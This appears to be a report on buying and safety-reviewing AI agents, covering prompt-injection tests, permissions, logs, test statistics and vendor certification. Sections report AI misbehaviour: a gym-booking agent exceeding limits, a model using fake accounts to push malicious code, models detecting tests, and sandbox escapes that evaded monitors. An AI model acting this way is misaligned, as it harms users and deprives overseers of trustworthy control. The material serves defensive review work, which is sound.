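Some of these changes are easy to miss. The risk-intelligence company RANE (2026) reports that in July Anthropic set Fable 5 to pass some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to an older model, Opus 4.8. A company that re-tested only when a product's version number changed would have missed this.

Re-testing an agent is expensive, so some companies avoid it by keeping their current model. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that companies had become more reluctant to switch models for agents, because they had tuned long instructions to one model and a change at one step could disrupt every later step. If a company stays on an old version, its test results still apply, but it misses the vendor's later fixes.

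Other companies sign shorter contracts, so they face the next full decision sooner. In the Levelpath survey, 36% of buyers had shortened their contracts. Many companies also review their tools between renewals. Fu and colleagues found that 48% re-evaluated AI tools at fixed intervals of six months or less, and another 29% did so on a rolling basis. These reviews may cover price or performance but not safety.

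Vought's April memorandum encourages agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or return to the previous version if the new one falls short. It also tells agencies to consider requiring vendors to give notice before adding AI features. The GSA clause is less strict on timing, since a vendor can apparently report a change up to seven days after making it. A private company can ask for similar terms, but a small customer has little power to insist on them.

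### When the model disappears

Customers lost access to Fable 5 three days after its release. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a more advanced model focused on cybersecurity. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

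If the retailer's agent had run only on Fable 5, its staff would have spent those weeks processing refunds by hand or switched to a model they had never tested. A promise of reliable service would not have kept the agent running, because the vendor had to obey the government. Public buyers faced another interruption earlier in the year. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) describes how the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute with the Department of Defense.

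This is why buyers ask whether an agent can run on a second model and whether staff could do the work without it. Many companies already pay for several models. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 37% used five or more, mainly because different models suit different tasks. A second model is a useful backup only if the company has tested the agent on it, which lengthens the original approval. During an outage, a company that skipped those tests will have to choose between stopping work and using an unreviewed agent.

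### Is the delay worth it?

Any delay in approving an agent prevents some harm, such as a deleted database, until the agent is switched on. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what the agent could destroy and how the company uses the time.

The agent in the earlier example is worth €250,000 a year on average, after allowing for a 5% annual chance of a €1 million loss. Three extra months of review therefore cost €62,500. If the review lowers the chance of the loss to 2%, it saves an average of €30,000 a year and takes just over two years to pay for itself, by which time the company may have replaced the agent. If the possible loss is €10 million instead, the expected loss without the review is €500,000 a year. That is more than the €300,000 the agent saves, so the company is better off waiting for the review, which lowers the expected loss to €200,000 a year and makes the agent worth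 having.

Waiting also lets a company learn from other people's trouble. A buyer that held off on Fable 5 until July missed the withdrawal altogether.

Survey evidence does not settle whether slower approval leads to better purchases. G2 Digital Markets' *The State of Software Buying in 2026* found that 66% of 3,385 decision-makers had suffered disruption from new software, regretted a purchase or both in the previous 18 months. That is a reason to choose carefully, but it does not show that slower buyers did better. Delay can also defeat the purpose of a purchase. In a Software Finder survey cited by IT Brew, 45% of US buyers said a purchase had taken so long that the original need became irrelevant. In a 2025 White House statement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement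 processes".

Much of the delay does not improve safety. A company learns nothing about an agent while the application sits in a lawyer's inbox for three weeks. The wait also doesn't prevent harm if employees turn to unapproved tools in the meantime. In the Levelpath survey, a quarter of buyers said teams at their company had built AI tools without involving the purchasing department.

The case for delay is therefore strongest for an agent's most dangerous permissions, and a company can grant the others before it has finished reviewing these. After a short review, the retailer could let its agent draft refunds for clerks to approve, then give it access to the payment system once a longer review is finished.

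## What does a safety review of an agent examine?

A safety review examines how much harm an agent could do with the access it gets, and whether staff would notice in time to limit the damage. Reviewers also test the agent's behavior, but a few hundred tests cannot rule out a rare failure, so much of the work goes into limiting the harm any one failure could do.

### Software that chooses its own steps

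A company reviewing an ordinary refund program can find out what the program does. An employee enters an order number, and the program checks the delivery date against the policy and issues or denies the refund. Reviewers look for flaws in the code, check who can log in and ask where the vendor stores the data.

An agent has no fixed list of steps for reviewers to read. The model picks which tools to use and in what order, and it may treat two identical requests differently. It also receives the customer's complaint and the company's instructions both as text, which is why prompt injection works.

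The main official advice on adopting agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, released it on 1 May together with the Australians, the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each one:

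| Risk | What goes wrong | An example from the agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs | Attackers take over a minor tool and use a purchasing agent's access to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | A careless set-up leaves an opening | A support agent relies on old permission checks, and an attacker gets through to billing and refunds |
| Behaviour | The agent reaches its goal in a way nobody intended, or obeys an attacker | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
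| Structural | An error spreads between connected agents and tools | One agent invents an answer and others accept it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell what caused an action | Several agents approve a payment, and scattered logs hide which one erred |

They advise organisations to deploy agents in stages, never to give them broad access, and to use them only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. They also suggest asking whether the task needs an agent. A shop that always refunds lost parcels, for instance, could use a simple rule instead.

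Taken literally, this advice excludes many of the agents that companies want, because an agent that answers customers usually has to read their data. A review can still make a proposed agent less risky by removing access and adding limits.

Much of that work is familiar, and the agencies recommend handling agents within existing security procedures. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, wrote in a blog post in August that many of the identity problems with agents are decades old.

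### What the agent can reach

Before judging anything else, reviewers usually need a map of what data the agent reads, which companies receive it, and how long each keeps it. The map is often longer than one for ordinary software because the vendor may pass text to the model's developer and to any outside tool the agent calls. The vendor may also want to keep prompts for its own safety monitoring. Without a map, a company can leak personal data to a business it doesn't know about.

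The agent also needs its own identity. If it uses an employee's login, it gets all of that employee's access, the logs cannot show which of them acted, and the company cannot lock out one without the other. The agencies recommend a separate identity for each agent, with credentials that expire when the job is done, because a thief can use a stolen permanent password until somebody notices.

To apply least privilege, reviewers check each of the agent's permissions and remove those the task does not require. It also matters where the company enforces a limit, because the model may misread an instruction such as "Never refund more than €100", or an attacker may override it, whereas a limit in the payment system holds whatever the model does.

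In Australia, an AI assistant that was supposed to reserve gym classes changed the booking system to book further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), the user had not approved either action, and the agent could not reverse the removal. A booking system that rejected such changes would have stopped the agent however it interpreted the request.

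American agencies now tell developers to expect this kind of behaviour. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends designing controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses and faulty settings. The ten practices are voluntary. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say they may also apply to deployers. (The document uses "SI agent", for "super intelligence", where earlier guidance had "AI agent", so a reviewer who searches only for the older term could miss it.)

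### Planted instructions and human approval

Reviewers test for prompt injection by hiding instructions in material the agent will read, such as emails, web pages and notes in customer records, and checking whether it follows them. Filters catch some attacks, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks. Reviewers should therefore assume that some planted instructions will get through and examine what the agent could then do. One precaution is to have one agent read messages and another, which never sees them, make payments.

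Human approval is meant to catch the serious mistakes that remain. The agencies recommend it for actions that would do a lot of damage or be hard to reverse, such as deleting important records, and they want the company, not the agent, to decide which actions need it.

If an agent asks for approval too often, people stop reading the requests. Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI*, a summary of NIST's August post, calls a system that asks at every step a "pop-up farm." Reviewers should also check what the approver sees. An agent that has misread an order will summarise it wrongly, so a clerk who sees only the summary will probably approve the mistake.

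### After something goes wrong

Staff use logs to find out what an agent did, so the logs need to record what it read, which tools it used and what it changed, as well as its final answer. The agent must not be able to edit the logs. In one of the joint guidance's scenarios, a malicious employee asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

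A company also needs a way to stop the agent and undo its work. Closing the chat window may leave tasks running, so reviewers check that staff can revoke the agent's credentials and cancel queued tasks. Staff can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't unsend an email, so the ability to stop the agent is more useful when an action takes longer to become final.

Incident reporting determines who hears about a failure and how soon. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. This definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because an attacker instructed those. A retailer's reporting plan has to cover both control incidents and prompt injection, because customers lose the same money either way. The agencies also want organisations to record near misses.

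Behaviour tests can themselves cause harm. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept malicious code. A company should therefore test a refund agent on a copy of its payment system that has no connection to the real one.

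### Reviewing a refund agent

Suppose the retailer from the previous section receives 6,000 refund requests a month, and a vendor offers it a support agent that reads customer records and pays refunds of up to €100 without approval. The retailer, its findings and the figures are invented. The reviewers may accept an outside auditor's attestation for some matters, such as the security of the vendor's servers, but they themselves have to examine the agent's access to the retailer's own systems.

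| Check | Question | Finding | Condition of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data flows | What does the vendor receive? | The whole customer record | Only the message, order, price and delivery date |
| Identity | Whose account does the agent use? | A manager's, with a permanent password | Its own, with credentials that expire |
| Least privilege | How much can it pay out? | €100 per refund, any number of refunds | One refund per order, to the original card, and €2,000 a day in all |
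| Prompt injection | Does it obey text in a complaint? | Two of 200 planted instructions produced a refund | The payment system checks each refund against the order |
| Human approval | Who checks its decisions? | Nobody, up to €100 | A clerk approves refunds above €20 and all refusals |
| Logs | Can staff reconstruct a case? | Only the replies are on record | A log of every lookup and payment, which the agent cannot edit |
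| Stop and undo | What happens when staff switch it off? | Refunds in the queue still go out | The switch clears the queue, and payments wait 24 hours |
| Behaviour tests | Does it follow the refund policy? | No harmful action in 300 ordinary cases | New tests before any higher limit |
| Incident reporting | Who reports a failure, and to whom? | The contract does not say | The vendor warns the retailer within a day, and customers get a contact |

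The most serious finding is that the agent has no limit on its total payments. An agent that pays €100 every two seconds pays out €180,000 in an hour without exceeding its €100 per-payment limit. With a daily limit of €2,000, the retailer can lose at most €6,000 over a three-day weekend, and it can cancel any payment still in its 24-hour wait.

The reviewers then repeat the attack. The agent still obeys two of the planted instructions, but the payment system blocks both refunds because the orders do not qualify. The agent is still vulnerable, and a dishonest customer with a genuine €15 order might persuade it to give an undeserved refund, at a loss of €15.

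Refusals need a separate safeguard, because a limit on payments doesn't help a customer whose kettle arrived broken and whose claim the agent rejects. Wrongful refusals save the retailer money in the short run, so they are less likely to show up in its accounts.

The retailer approves the agent for three months. It may draft every reply and pay refunds of up to €20 on its own. These refunds make up 3,600 of the 6,000 monthly requests. They average €12, so the total on a normal day is about €1,440, which is below the limit. Clerks approve another 1,800 refunds between €20 and €100, which takes about 60 hours a month at two minutes each, and they handle larger claims themselves. The agent cannot change or delete customer records.

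### What 300 clean tests show

If an agent fails at a true rate *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent tests without a harmful action is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* tests with no harmful action, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

The retailer's 300 clean tests therefore leave a failure rate of 1% possible. At that rate, 36 of the 3,600 payments the agent makes alone each month would be wrong, costing up to €720. The retailer can accept that loss, but not a 1% chance of the agent deleting the customer database each time it handles a request, so 300 clean tests would not justify giving the agent permission to delete the database.

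Bounding the failure rate at 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. At one minute per result, a person would need 500 hours to check them. If one test fails, the retailer needs about 47,000 tests, with no second failure, to reach the same bound. Lowering the limit on refunds takes much less work. For the same number of payments, cutting the limit from €100 to €20 reduces the largest expected loss as much as running five times as many clean tests would.

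The calculation holds only if the tests resemble the agent's real work and each one adds new information. If the reviewers wrote ten complaints and ran each of them 30 times, and the agent's mistakes depend on the wording of the complaint, they have closer to ten tests than 300. With ten tests and no mistakes, the agent's error rate could still be as high as 26%. Tests from a quiet month may also be a poor guide to how the agent will perform in January, when customers return Christmas presents without receipts.

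The two successes in 200 planted instructions do not mean that 1% of attacks will succeed, because attackers do not choose their messages at random and can reuse a wording once they find that it works.

The joint guidance says that current evaluation methods can give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reproduce real conditions. It says these gaps can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

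### When the model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in actual use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's tests of models before their release. In 96% of runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

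An agent that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, or act differently if it does. For a pessimistic estimate, suppose that an agent behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in 96% of the retailer's 300 cases. Only 12 cases then show how it behaves when it is not suspicious, and even if it passes all 12, its failure rate in that condition could still be 22%. The retailer would need 7,500 tests to bring that bound back down to 1%, and no number would be enough if the agent recognised every test.

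Nobody has published a good estimate of how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, signals inside the model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for the company's Opus 5.5. Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how far this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the test with the fake accounts. Better training could explain it, and so could awareness of being tested.

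Realistic tests help because, as AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes, inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal a test to the model. The retailer has an advantage over a laboratory here because it can test the agent on copies of old complaints, with personal details removed. It can then run the agent on live requests, which contain no signs of a test, while clerks approve every payment.

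The retailer can also watch the agent after release. Companies often use a second AI model for this, because agents produce more records than people can read. But in the AISI technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

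One of these properties is that models write out their reasoning, which a monitor can read. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A log of an agent's written reasoning may therefore leave out more of what led to an action.

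AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused, which were 64% of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, so the rate does not apply to a shop's support agent.

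The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. This is another reason for strict permissions. They block some harmful actions outright and may force an agent to take more steps to get around them, which gives a monitor more to detect.

### Standards in draft, and practice behind them

NIST has not finished a standard for agents that reviewers could apply. It began its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to work on agents' security, identity and connections to other systems (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST also planned sessions to hear from banks, health care and education about their difficulties with agents.

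Public work on identity is the furthest along. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents, and was open for comment until April. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a series of posts on the subject in October. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the proposed project does not aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources. That gap will matter to the retailer when customers start sending their own agents to ask for refunds.

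NIST has also proposed versions of its general security control catalogue for single agents and for groups of agents. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and the defences against them, with comments open until 18 December. The classification should give reviewers and vendors a common vocabulary, but it does not set a minimum level of safety for agents.

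Many companies are not ready to carry out a review like the retailer's. In the Deloitte survey, only about one in five respondents said their company had a mature model for governing agents. Respondents judged their own companies, so the true share may be lower.

The technology news site VentureBeat has reported that some companies' agents passed internal evaluations and then failed customers. This can happen even when everyone is careful. An agent that makes a harmful mistake once in 300 cases has a 37% chance of passing 300 tests. At the retailer, it would then make about 12 such mistakes a month among the refunds it pays alone.

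## What proof of trustworthiness can a vendor offer?

A vendor can show buyers audit reports, certificates and test results, and promise to pay if its agent causes a loss. The most common audit report covers how the vendor protects data, not how its agent behaves. Certificates for agents are new, and vendors usually cap what they will pay at far less than the largest loss an agent could cause.

| Proof | Who issues it | What it covers | How often | What it leaves out |
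|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm | Controls over customers' data | Usually once a year | Whether the agent acts properly |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | How the company manages AI | Three-year cycle with yearly checks | The conduct of any one agent |
| AIUC-1 certificate | The start-up AIUC, with an outside auditor | An agent the vendor chooses, and the controls around it | Yearly audit, quarterly tests | Agents and settings outside the chosen scope |
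| System card | The model's developer | The model's test results, limits and risks | When a model comes out | The buyer's tools, data and permissions |
| Safety framework | The model's developer | Which dangers the developer will test for, and how it will respond | Whenever the developer revises it | Whether the developer keeps its word |
| Outside test | A government institute or testing company | A model or agent on a fixed set of tasks | Irregularly | Other tasks and later versions |

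### Certifying the company or the agent

American accountants have issued SOC reports since 2011, under rules from their professional body, the AICPA. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* explains that a SOC 2 report can address security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A vendor need not include all five, so a buyer has to check which ones the accountant examined and whether the report is type 1 or type 2. Type 1 covers the design of the controls on a single date, while type 2 covers how they worked over several months.

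Suppose the vendor of the retailer's refund agent has a clean type 2 report. The accountant may have confirmed that former employees lose their logins and that the vendor reviews access to its servers, but probably never tested the agent with a complaint containing a hidden instruction. A consumer using the same agent would not normally see the report, because accountants restrict it to readers who know enough about the vendor's service.

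ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI across an organisation. An auditor checks that the company has policies, assigns responsibilities and assesses risks. In July 2025, ISO published requirements for the bodies that carry out these audits, which should make certificates more consistent (ISO, 2025). But Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues point out in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) that a company could satisfy the whole standard and still sell a product with no measurable benefit to its users.

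AIUC-1 is an attempt to certify the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025, with more than 50 controls covering risks such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. An outside auditor reviews policies, processes and operational controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation as an auditor, says that auditors must review production code, settings and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says in *What is AIUC-1* (2026) that the process usually takes four to eight weeks. Sensiba and Schellman both earn fees from these audits.

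The certificate's value to a buyer depends heavily on what it covers. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit and with which tools. A vendor could certify a support agent that only answers questions, then sell the retailer a version that also pays refunds. Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy some safety controls, and that the certificate reflects the yearly audit, so buyers should ask for the latest quarterly results. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC itself recommended a documented conclusion for each material or high-risk deployment. The retailer would still need its own review even if the certificate covered the right product.

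Some certificates last much longer than the product they describe. The *Service Terms for AI Safety Certificate Services* (2026) from UL, a product-testing company, set a validity of three years. In the six months after June 2026, Anthropic released two successors to Fable 5. The terms also allow UL to write the criteria itself if none exist. A buyer should therefore read the assessment report that comes with the certificate to see what UL tested and against which criteria.

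### Evidence that developers publish

A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a model and what went wrong. It can be detailed and useful, but the developer chooses what to include. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that candour puts a company at a disadvantage, because documenting a weakness shows regulators, competitors and people suing the company where its faults are. A competitor that publishes little avoids that disadvantage. A buyer who only counts the failures in two system cards may therefore prefer the developer that searched for them less thoroughly.

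Safety frameworks mostly concern severe dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. They state which abilities the developer will test for and which safeguards it will apply if it finds them. These commitments matter to the public, but the retailer can learn little from them about wrongly refused refunds. If the vendor built its agent on another company's model, that company's framework and system card also don't cover the instructions and tools the vendor added.

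Outside testers, such as AISI and Gray Swan with its public tracker, have less reason than vendors do to flatter the product. But they have to choose which tasks and which version of the model to test, and that version may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite METR, an independent testing organisation, as saying that testing a model's abilities before release is no longer enough to hold developers to account.

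### Promises to pay

A warranty can be evidence of quality as well as a remedy. The vendor promises that something about its product is true and owes damages if it is not. Suppose a vendor promises to cover every error for the firm that runs 50,000 tasks a month, where each error costs €200. An agent that errs once in 1,000 tasks would cost its vendor €10,000 a month, while one that errs once in 10,000 would cost €1,000. The vendor of the more reliable agent can afford to charge less for the warranty, so buyers can use the price to judge reliability, which they could not easily test themselves.

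Vendors rarely make an open-ended promise. More often, they offer an indemnity, a promise to cover particular claims by outsiders, and a liability cap, which limits the total they will pay. Many AI vendors indemnify business customers against copyright claims, but that doesn't cover a retailer's losses when its agent refunds the wrong people.

Anthropic's standard terms show how much depends on the type of account. These are the main differences between the versions in force in late 2025:

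| Clause | Business terms | Consumer terms |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the customer's text | Anthropic may not use it | Anthropic may use it unless the user opts out, and in some cases even then |
| Copyright claims by outsiders | Anthropic defends the paying customer, with exceptions | No equivalent promise |
| Most that Anthropic will pay | Fees from the previous 12 months | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is more |
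| Accuracy of the output | No guarantee | No guarantee |

A person who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120 under these consumer terms, unless local law overrides the cap. A business that pays €60,000 a year would have a cap of €60,000, unless it negotiated a higher one.

A cap also weakens the vendor's reason to prevent rare disasters. In the earlier example, the firm had about a 6% chance each year of losing a database worth €5 million, an expected loss of €300,000. With a €60,000 cap, the vendor's expected share is €3,600. Halving the risk would save the customer €150,000 a year on average and the vendor €1,800. If the improvement cost the vendor €50,000, it would have little financial reason to make it, apart from its reputation. Standard terms often exclude lost data and lost profits, so the customer might not recover even the capped amount.

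### Insurance for agent errors

Insurance can cover a loss that the vendor could not or would not pay. It can also give the insurer a financial reason to check the agent. LRQA, which offers services for AIUC-1, says that the certificate made it possible to insure ElevenLabs' voice agents. Customers should ask whether such a policy covers them or only the vendor. If it covers only the vendor, the customer may receive nothing unless the vendor is legally liable, and the contract may already limit that liability.

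Ordinary business insurance may not cover harm caused by an AI agent. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes general-liability cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. Insurers choose whether to add these exclusions, so two businesses with otherwise similar policies may have different cover.

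Insurers have particular reason to be careful with agents, because a faulty model update could make thousands of them fail on the same day. Shop fires usually happen independently, and premiums that would cover them might not cover so many failures at once.

Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI failures. In 2025, Armilla launched one with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. If the insurer expected an agent to get 95% of cases right, the policy may not cover a mistake among the other 5%.

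### Who can act when a vendor breaks its word?

Suppose a vendor promises to tell customers before it changes the model behind its agent, then changes it without warning. If the promise appeared only on the vendor's website, a customer might have a claim for misrepresentation, but would probably have to show that it relied on the promise and lost money as a result. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, but it chooses its cases. The vendor can also withdraw the promise for the future by editing the page.

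Companies sometimes abandon voluntary arrangements. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that Meta disbanded its responsible-AI team, Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society division, and OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its safety work. These decisions did not necessarily make any product less safe, but outsiders who had relied on the teams had little say in the changes.

If the promise is in the contract, the retailer can claim for the breach and perhaps leave without a penalty. The wording still needs to be specific enough for a court to apply. "The vendor will give 14 days' notice of any model change" is much easier to enforce than "the vendor will use AI responsibly". Zero data retention, a contract term under which the vendor does not store a customer's prompts and outputs, also needs precise wording, because its stated exceptions determine how much protection the customer gets. The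 contract generally gives rights only to the retailer, not to the shopper whose refund the new model refused.

A legal duty protects people who never signed a contract, and the vendor cannot remove it by changing its terms. A regulator can investigate and fine the vendor, although an affected customer may not be able to force the regulator to act. The duty applies only where and when the law is in force. A buyer that does not want to wait for the EU's postponed rules on high-risk systems can put similar duties in its contract.

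### When the audited company pays the auditor

Vendors usually choose and pay their own auditors. A careful auditor can still reach an honest conclusion, but one that finds many faults may lose the next contract. The risk of a lenient audit grows when a software company acts as an intermediary between the vendor and the auditor. Dozens of companies now sell tools that collect evidence for SOC 2 audits, and some refer customers to accounting firms that sign large numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, told Journal of Accountancy that some firms' reports are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo".

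Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* identifies arrangements that can threaten an auditor's independence. A tool company may set the audit fee, impose a deadline, supply most of the auditor's clients, or charge the auditor for access to the evidence. An auditor who depends on that company may find it hard to tell the client that the audit needs another month.

AIUC-1 also involves a conflict of interest. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. According to Schellman, it also helps vendors fix gaps before it tests them. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit-rating agencies, which collected fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that a bad certificate would cost them money through insurance claims. That argument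 is reasonable as long as AIUC bears a substantial part of the losses rather than passing most of them to other insurers.

The most serious recent dispute concerns Delve, an American start-up that sells software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other attestations. In March 2026 a former client published *Delve* under a pseudonym (DeepDelver, 2026). It alleges that the company wrote auditors' conclusions for them, supplied minutes of board meetings that never happened and used audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. DeepDelver says their employer received a public web page listing its security measures before it had done any of the work, and admits that the employer adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it didn't have time to rewrite them.

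IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports allegations that some conclusions existed before the audit period ended. It says that if the allegations are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on attestations that do not reflect real testing.

Delve denies faking reports. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final opinions, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It describes the board minutes and policies as templates for customers to correct, and says that similar wording is normal when companies follow the same standards. Delve's founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. In early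 April, co-founder Karun Kaushik admitted that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, and the company offered free re-audits and dropped some audit firms, according to the Mexican university UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

Neither the admission nor the removal proves fraud. The two accounts also overlap, because Delve says it gives customers a draft report before the auditors test anything. A draft at that stage can properly describe a company's systems, but not the results of tests that nobody has run. Much of the dispute therefore depends on what the drafts contained and what the auditors did with them.

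Companies can share a list of controls, but Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that an audit fails professional standards if the accountant uses the same risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for each client instead of adapting them to the client's risks. One report may not reveal this, so the guidance suggests that reviewers of a suspect firm compare several, often about five. A large buyer that holds reports from many vendors can make a similar comparison. A small buyer can at least look up the auditor's peer review results and ask how it chose its tests.

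### The case for independent certification

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want a certificate that lets buyers compare AI systems and reward the better ones. They scored ten existing standards, laws and tools, and found that none required proof that a system benefits the people it affects. Only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss scheme, scored "strong" for giving the market a clear signal. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, based on public documents.

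Their proposal has five design requirements. Results must be standard enough for buyers to compare products. Evaluators must examine deployed systems over time, including the people and rules around them. They must measure benefits as well as harm, and they must be free of conflicts of interest. The result must be simple enough to use in purchasing, investment and regulation. An evaluation of the refund agent could check whether customers with valid claims get their money sooner, as well as whether the agent resists planted instructions.

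It is hard to make evaluations both realistic and comparable. One shop may let an agent pay €20 without approval, while another lets it pay €500, so the same product would get different results in each. If the certifier tests both agents in a standard shop, buyers can compare them, but the results are less informative about how either agent would behave in its real shop. The proposal would require stronger evidence for higher tiers of certificate, but tiers would not remove this difficulty.

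In response to the objection that companies cannot measure all this, the paper argues that leading developers already keep test results, monitoring logs and incident records. Certifiers could start by standardising and checking those, then raise the requirements as measurement improves. The argument is more convincing for harm than for benefit, since the paper itself says no mature, widely used measures of benefit exist.

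Others might prefer legislation because it has democratic authority and can compel companies to comply. Papakonstantinou and colleagues agree that law should set the minimum, but argue that certification can adapt faster and reward vendors that do more. They cite a Connecticut law, signed in June 2026, that creates a pilot programme for independent organisations to check AI systems against the state's goals.

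The paper also accepts that a certificate will change little if buyers care only about price, speed or brand. It therefore proposes building certification into purchasing rules, insurance prices and investors' checks. Its model is SOC 2, which became nearly compulsory without any law once large buyers demanded it. But that demand also created a market for fast, cheap reports, and the same could happen with a new certificate unless someone regularly checks the certifiers. The paper calls for independent oversight and for reviews of whether different certifiers reach consistent results. The evidence from SOC 2 suggests that these may be its most important safeguards.

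### A certificate for one version

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a narrower "trust certificate" that covers one version of an agent within a defined range of operation. That range specifies the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, the safety rules it must never break, the regulations that apply and how independently it may act. The retailer's certificate might allow the agent to read orders and pay up to €20, but not to delete records.

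The certificate records this range, the tests, the results, the verdict and the date. A digital signature ties it to the agent's code, the model version and the version of the industry rules behind the tests. If any of these changes, the certificate becomes invalid. If the retailer's agent had held a certificate for Fable 5, the certificate should have lapsed when Anthropic began sending some tasks to Opus 4.8. In practice, the retailer would learn of such a change only if the vendor disclosed it or the retailer had a technical way to detect it.

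An agent that passes at least 95% of its tests gets approval. Between 80% and 95%, a person with the right authority must decide, and below 80% the system blocks deployment. The tests must also cover at least 95% of the applicable regulatory requirements, where coverage is

coverage = requirements with at least one test ÷ all applicable requirements.

This measures how complete the tests are, not whether the agent passes them.

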